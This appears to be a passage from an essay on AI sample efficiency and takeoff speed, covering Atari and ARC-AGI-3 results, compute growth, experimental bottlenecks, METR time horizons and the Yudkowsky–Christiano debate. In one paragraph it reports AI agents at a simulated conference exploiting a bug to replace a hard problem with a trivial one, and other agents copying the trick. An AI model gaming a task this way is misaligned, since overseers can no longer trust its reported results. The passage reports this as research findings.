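Some of what people know may come from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a trained network. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. If he is right, what AI lacks could be compact, and researchers might find it without repeating evolution.

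Children also learn from far more than words. Each retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, or about 2 × 10^15 bits by the age of twelve. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains less than a tenth of that, if each token carries about four bits. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply much less, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. But his main answer is that people born blind or deaf lose much of this data and are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the same argument. He thinks more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual, so if the volume of data explained human intelligence, blindness should harm reasoning far more than it does.

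Byrnes accepts that a teenager's 30 hours behind the wheel are not comparable with Waymo's whole training record. But he argues that no known general learning algorithm could become a competent driver after 30 hours in a car, even if it were first given the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds. If one could, he says, this approach would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla actually did. A driving network has to fit on the car's own computer, which holds a far smaller network than a data centre can, but Byrnes doesn't think this explains the failure.

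### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more direct comparison. In a standard test called Atari 100k, a program gets about two hours of play on each of 26 old Atari games. That is roughly how long the professional games tester who set the human scores practiced, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts each game knowing nothing about it. As it plays, it learns to predict how the screen will change and what reward each action will bring. It can then try out moves in its own model of the game, much as AlphaZero searched ahead using the real rules, and it keeps learning from its past play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean 2.43.

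The scores behind those averages varied widely between games. The program scored below the tester on 11 of the 26. It was about 14 times as good as the tester at Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks and gets points constantly. In Private Eye, a detective game in which useful clues are far apart, it scored 100 points to the tester's 69,571. In Freeway, it never got the chicken across the road. The program has no prior knowledge that a detective should look for clues, so it has to come across a reward by accident before it can learn from one.

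Even so, a program with no prior knowledge of the world beat an experienced adult at more than half the games after the same amount of play, so it is hard to argue that machine learning is inherently wasteful. Byrnes is less impressed by programs that practise inside their own models. If AlphaZero had needed only a hundred real games to learn the rules and had played the other 40 million inside its own model, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. For Yudkowsky's claim, though, only evidence from the outside world counts. Simulated games use computing power, which AI developers can buy.

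### Learning unfamiliar games

Frontier models now start with a great deal of prior knowledge, as people do. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, has built a test of how quickly these models can learn something new. The test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another. They kept a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public could finish it.

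The test measures action efficiency. If a typical person finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, so an AI that needs ten times as many moves scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score nothing, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than people. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

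ARC Prize at first compared the AI with the second-best human player on each level. It switched to the median player because, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, an unlucky early choice on at least one level could rule out a good score however well someone played afterwards. It also raised the maximum score for each level from 100 to 115 percent. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

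In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The testers stopped a run once it had used five times as many moves as a human, and an AI that finishes a level just inside that limit still gets about 4 percent for it. The models therefore scored so low because they finished almost no levels, not because they used too many moves on the levels they finished.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with these tools, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer on average. The median covers only people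 who finished the level, and many did not. In the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI can learn from less experience than people need. It applies to learning with a rich prior, which Astra got from an enormous amount of training data. Astra also did a lot of thinking per move. Its 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

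ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. Its games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal, whereas much real work is open-ended. Models may also do well on tests of this kind because they have trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for puzzles from an earlier ARC test even though the prompt hadn't mentioned the code, which suggests it had trained on similar ones. To reduce this problem, the designers made the new test's private games deliberately unlike the public ones.

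Results from a different set of games support the finding about speed but not the near-perfect score. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight openly available reasoning models with 32 people who learned new games while in a brain scanner. The best models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. EfficientZero V2, the program that did so well at Atari, needed orders of magnitude more. But the models solved only 11 to 65 percent of levels, while people solved 75 percent. People also gained more from a win, typically needing 32 steps to win the same level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some smaller models repeated their first winning route even after identifying a shorter one.

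The researchers also tested a program with no neural network but a built-in list of the kinds of rules such games can have. It solved 64 percent of levels and learned about as fast as people. This supports the view that a good prior can make up for a lot of experience.

### Learning in context and learning by training

The figures for training and for new games seem to conflict because they measure different kinds of learning. Training changes a model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. The changes have to be small because the same parameters store everything else the model has learned, and a large correction for one fact could damage many others. In-context learning does not change the parameters. The model can compare a new question directly with everything it has read so far in the task, so it can use a fact it has seen only once. It acquired this ability during pretraining,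 which used trillions of tokens.

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared how people and language models learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Both learned from true-or-false statements about neighbouring pairs. Models that could read the earlier statements and answers passed 90 percent accuracy within two repetitions. People took ten repetitions, and models that learned by further training took 35.

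People were better at working out what followed from the statements. Models given further training on a statement such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" did no better than guessing when a question put the same fact the other way round. People mostly got such questions right, and the most successful had put all five names in order in their heads without being told to. The models that read the statements in context did better than the trained ones, but still made more mistakes than people when the ranking contradicted prior expectations. All of these models dated from 2024 or earlier and were much weaker than Astra.

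What a model learns in context is lost when the task ends, unless something saves it. Developers have tried to solve this by having AI agents write down lessons from each attempt and read them before the next. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, tested four such designs on three simple strategy games, and people still learned more efficiently. Most people improved within about a dozen games. The agents played 128 games each, and their improvements were erratic and often disappeared. In one game, the player places walls to trap a cat. The agents wrote themselves sensible advice about cutting off the cat's shortest escape route, but then went back to blocking the cat only when it was already near the edge.

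## How much calendar time learning takes

A system that wastes experience can still learn quickly if it gets enough experience each day. DeepMind's AlphaStar did this with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. It first learned to imitate about 18 years' worth of human games, then played an estimated 13,300 years of games against versions of itself. The self-play took 44 days, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players. It gathered experience at

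13,300 × 365 / 44 ≈ 110,000

times the rate of a player who never sleeps. A person who played around the clock for a year would get only one 13,300th as much practice, but would spend eight times as long on it.

### How copies share what they learn

A computer can run many games faster than people play them, and can run thousands at once. Each copy of the network plays its own games and sends back the records. The training program works out how the parameters should change, averages the changes over all the games, and gives every copy the new parameters. If an early attack beats a popular opening in one copy's games, the other copies can use it after the next few updates. People have to explain such lessons to each other, and each listener must practise separately.

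Copying also saves time once training is over. Training a second surgeon takes years, but running a second copy of a trained model requires only another computer. Genewein and colleagues list several such advantages that grow with computing power. AI systems can read several books in seconds, hold more in working memory and think faster on better hardware. Developers could also train a specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience, start as many copies as the work requires, and stop them afterwards.

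Learning from shared experience has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that observing someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make them. For example, a learner watching a recording of a driver braking may not be able to tell whether the driver was reacting to a pedestrian or to the car in front, so it may learn the wrong rule. Sharing also spreads bad habits as easily as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers.

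### How fast computing power is growing

The number of copies that developers can run depends on what Genewein and colleagues call effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips. They estimate that hardware provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, that spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give

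1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10 times a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Some measurements put the yearly gain in algorithms at 6-fold, which would raise the estimate to 22.5. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still divide the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

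This growth could make a large difference to research. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, because the easier ideas have been used up. Training that many people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do the work, a company could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by moving computers from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. They don't claim that 20 times as many researchers would make 20 times as much progress, and they leave open how gains in effective compute would translate into ability.

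### What copies cannot speed up

Many copies of an AI can't work on two steps at the same time when one step needs the result of the other. A plant breeder has the same problem. With a thousand fields, the breeder can test a thousand varieties in one season. But if a new variety takes ten generations of crossing, the breeder must wait for ten harvests, however many fields there are, because each cross depends on the results of the last. Even in self-play, extra copies make each update more reliable, but the updates still have to happen one after another.

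Suppose that a share s of a project's time goes on steps that nobody can hurry, and that AI does everything else k times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a laboratory spends 60 percent of a project waiting for cells to grow, an AI that does the rest of the work ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.56. An infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 1.67.

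Simulation removes the wait for real experiments only where the simulator is accurate enough to replace them. Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples of systems that nobody can simulate that precisely. Some feedback is slow by definition. A trial of five-year survival takes five years, however many patients enrol. Purely digital research also involves waiting, because AI researchers must run larger and larger training experiments and better chips must be manufactured.

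Even in protein design, where AI is already useful, learning which designs work takes laboratory time. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026), and a laboratory had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones. A laboratory can test many designs together, so the failures need not add much time, but a second round that builds on the first has to wait for the results.

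Genewein and colleagues also discuss a more speculative limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn concepts such as force and causality from people, who took centuries to extract them from observation. If models can't form such concepts themselves, they may have to learn to do so by interacting with the world, which might limit progress to the pace of experimental science. The paper treats this as an open question, along with other possible obstacles such as a shortage of training data, rising costs, the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work and deliberate slowdowns by governments.

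Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will bring sudden transformation, put more weight on real-world constraints. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that developers can work out many applications only by using them in real settings, where mistakes can do serious harm and organisations change slowly. They also think that few real tasks give AI as much room to outperform people as chess does. Computers can calculate far more chess moves than people can, but election forecasts are limited partly by chance, so extra intelligence may not improve them much. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

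They may be right about elections, but the proofs of 2026 show that there was a great deal of room above human performance in mathematics. An AI can also save time without doing better work than people, either by doing equally good work in a day instead of a month or by doing a thousand such jobs at once.

### Whether AI can manage with fewer experiments

The share s is not fixed. A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, so sample efficiency directly affects calendar speed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment, a second model (always the same one) writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and training small language models. Each attempt gets one Nvidia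 H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation, and experiments must run one at a time.

The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

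This is good evidence that AI can need fewer experiments than experts, at least in a field where experiments are quick. The measure counts only the time the chip is busy, so it doesn't show how many days a model would save once its thinking time is included. The tasks also have a clear score, which usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version.

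Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with a component new to the research literature. They found none in 540 of the models' submissions and none in the experts' submissions, so this result is better evidence about the tasks than about a difference between people and models.

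Two further tests suggest that computation can replace some experiments. In one, models predicted experiments' scores before seeing them. The best closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the next score would equal the last and the best prediction that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. In the other test, when Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, it needed about 28 percent less experimental computation to reach the same score. That gain could be chance, but it is the kind of trade Yudkowsky describes in his story *That Alien Message*, where more thought goes into each observation.

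Choosing a question is a different skill from choosing experiments to answer it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77 percent. An AI that runs experiments efficiently may therefore still choose the wrong problem to work on.

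### Progress between models

The most widely quoted measure of AI's speed, the 50 percent time horizon, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. A team at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues). They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. The best models of early 2025 managed tasks that take people about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

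A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works or how long it took to learn the skill. Every point on the trend is a different model that had finished training before the test. Similarly, winning times at successive Olympic Games show that runners are getting faster, but not how long any of them trained. The trend in horizons reflects more computing power, more data, better algorithms and the work of thousands of people, increasingly with AI's help.

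METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Success on checkable tasks also doesn't carry over fully to work that needs judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

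### Sudden or gradual gains

How much warning people get depends partly on whether progress comes in jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in November 2021, shortly after the release of EfficientZero, the predecessor of the Atari program that learns from two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero's large gain in sample efficiency contradicted Christiano's view that AI progress is usually gradual. He said the right measure of the gain was how much more experience the previous best program would need to catch up.

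Christiano guessed that the answer was about four times as much, perhaps more. The two previous years had brought gains of about two and four times, so he didn't find this shocking. He thought large jumps are rare on problems that many people work on, and that many people work on problems worth a lot of money. Few researchers were trying to make AI learn Atari games from so little play, and doing so had almost no economic value. Yudkowsky replied that AGI might also come from a neglected area of the field. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this being wrong, and expected any approach close to transforming the world to attract far more investment than language models had in 2021.

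In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander explained that Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would give people time to test weaker systems and involve governments. Yudkowsky thought progress could look smooth on a well-chosen graph and still surprise everyone. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces only a minor research paper, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

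Later events favour Christiano's view of where progress would come from. The frontier systems of 2026 are heavily funded language models and, unlike EfficientZero, are usually trained with reinforcement learning that does not involve planning inside a learned model. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that progress that year was somewhat faster than before but involved no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The economic test remains open because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one year.

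The pace of progress has not been steady. Time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did up to 2025, and the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to over 60 percent in six months. Unfinished levels score nothing, so a gradual gain in ability can produce a sudden rise in the score, much as Yudkowsky warned.

Even people who follow the trend closely have found it hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her forecast, although it was measured on a harder set of tasks.

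### Time to react

Lethality 1 ends with the claim that events won't necessarily, by default, move slowly enough for people to react easily. This can be true even if progress is gradual, because gradual progress can be fast. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, and two years is a short time for a government to write a law and put it into effect.

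AI may also be shortening the time between models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

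Slow experiments, factories and institutions will give people more time in some areas than in others. A new drug still has to go through trials, but an AI can learn to break into computers without a laboratory, and every copy has the skill at once. People can use the same abilities for defence. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. But a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, and many owners take weeks or months to do so.
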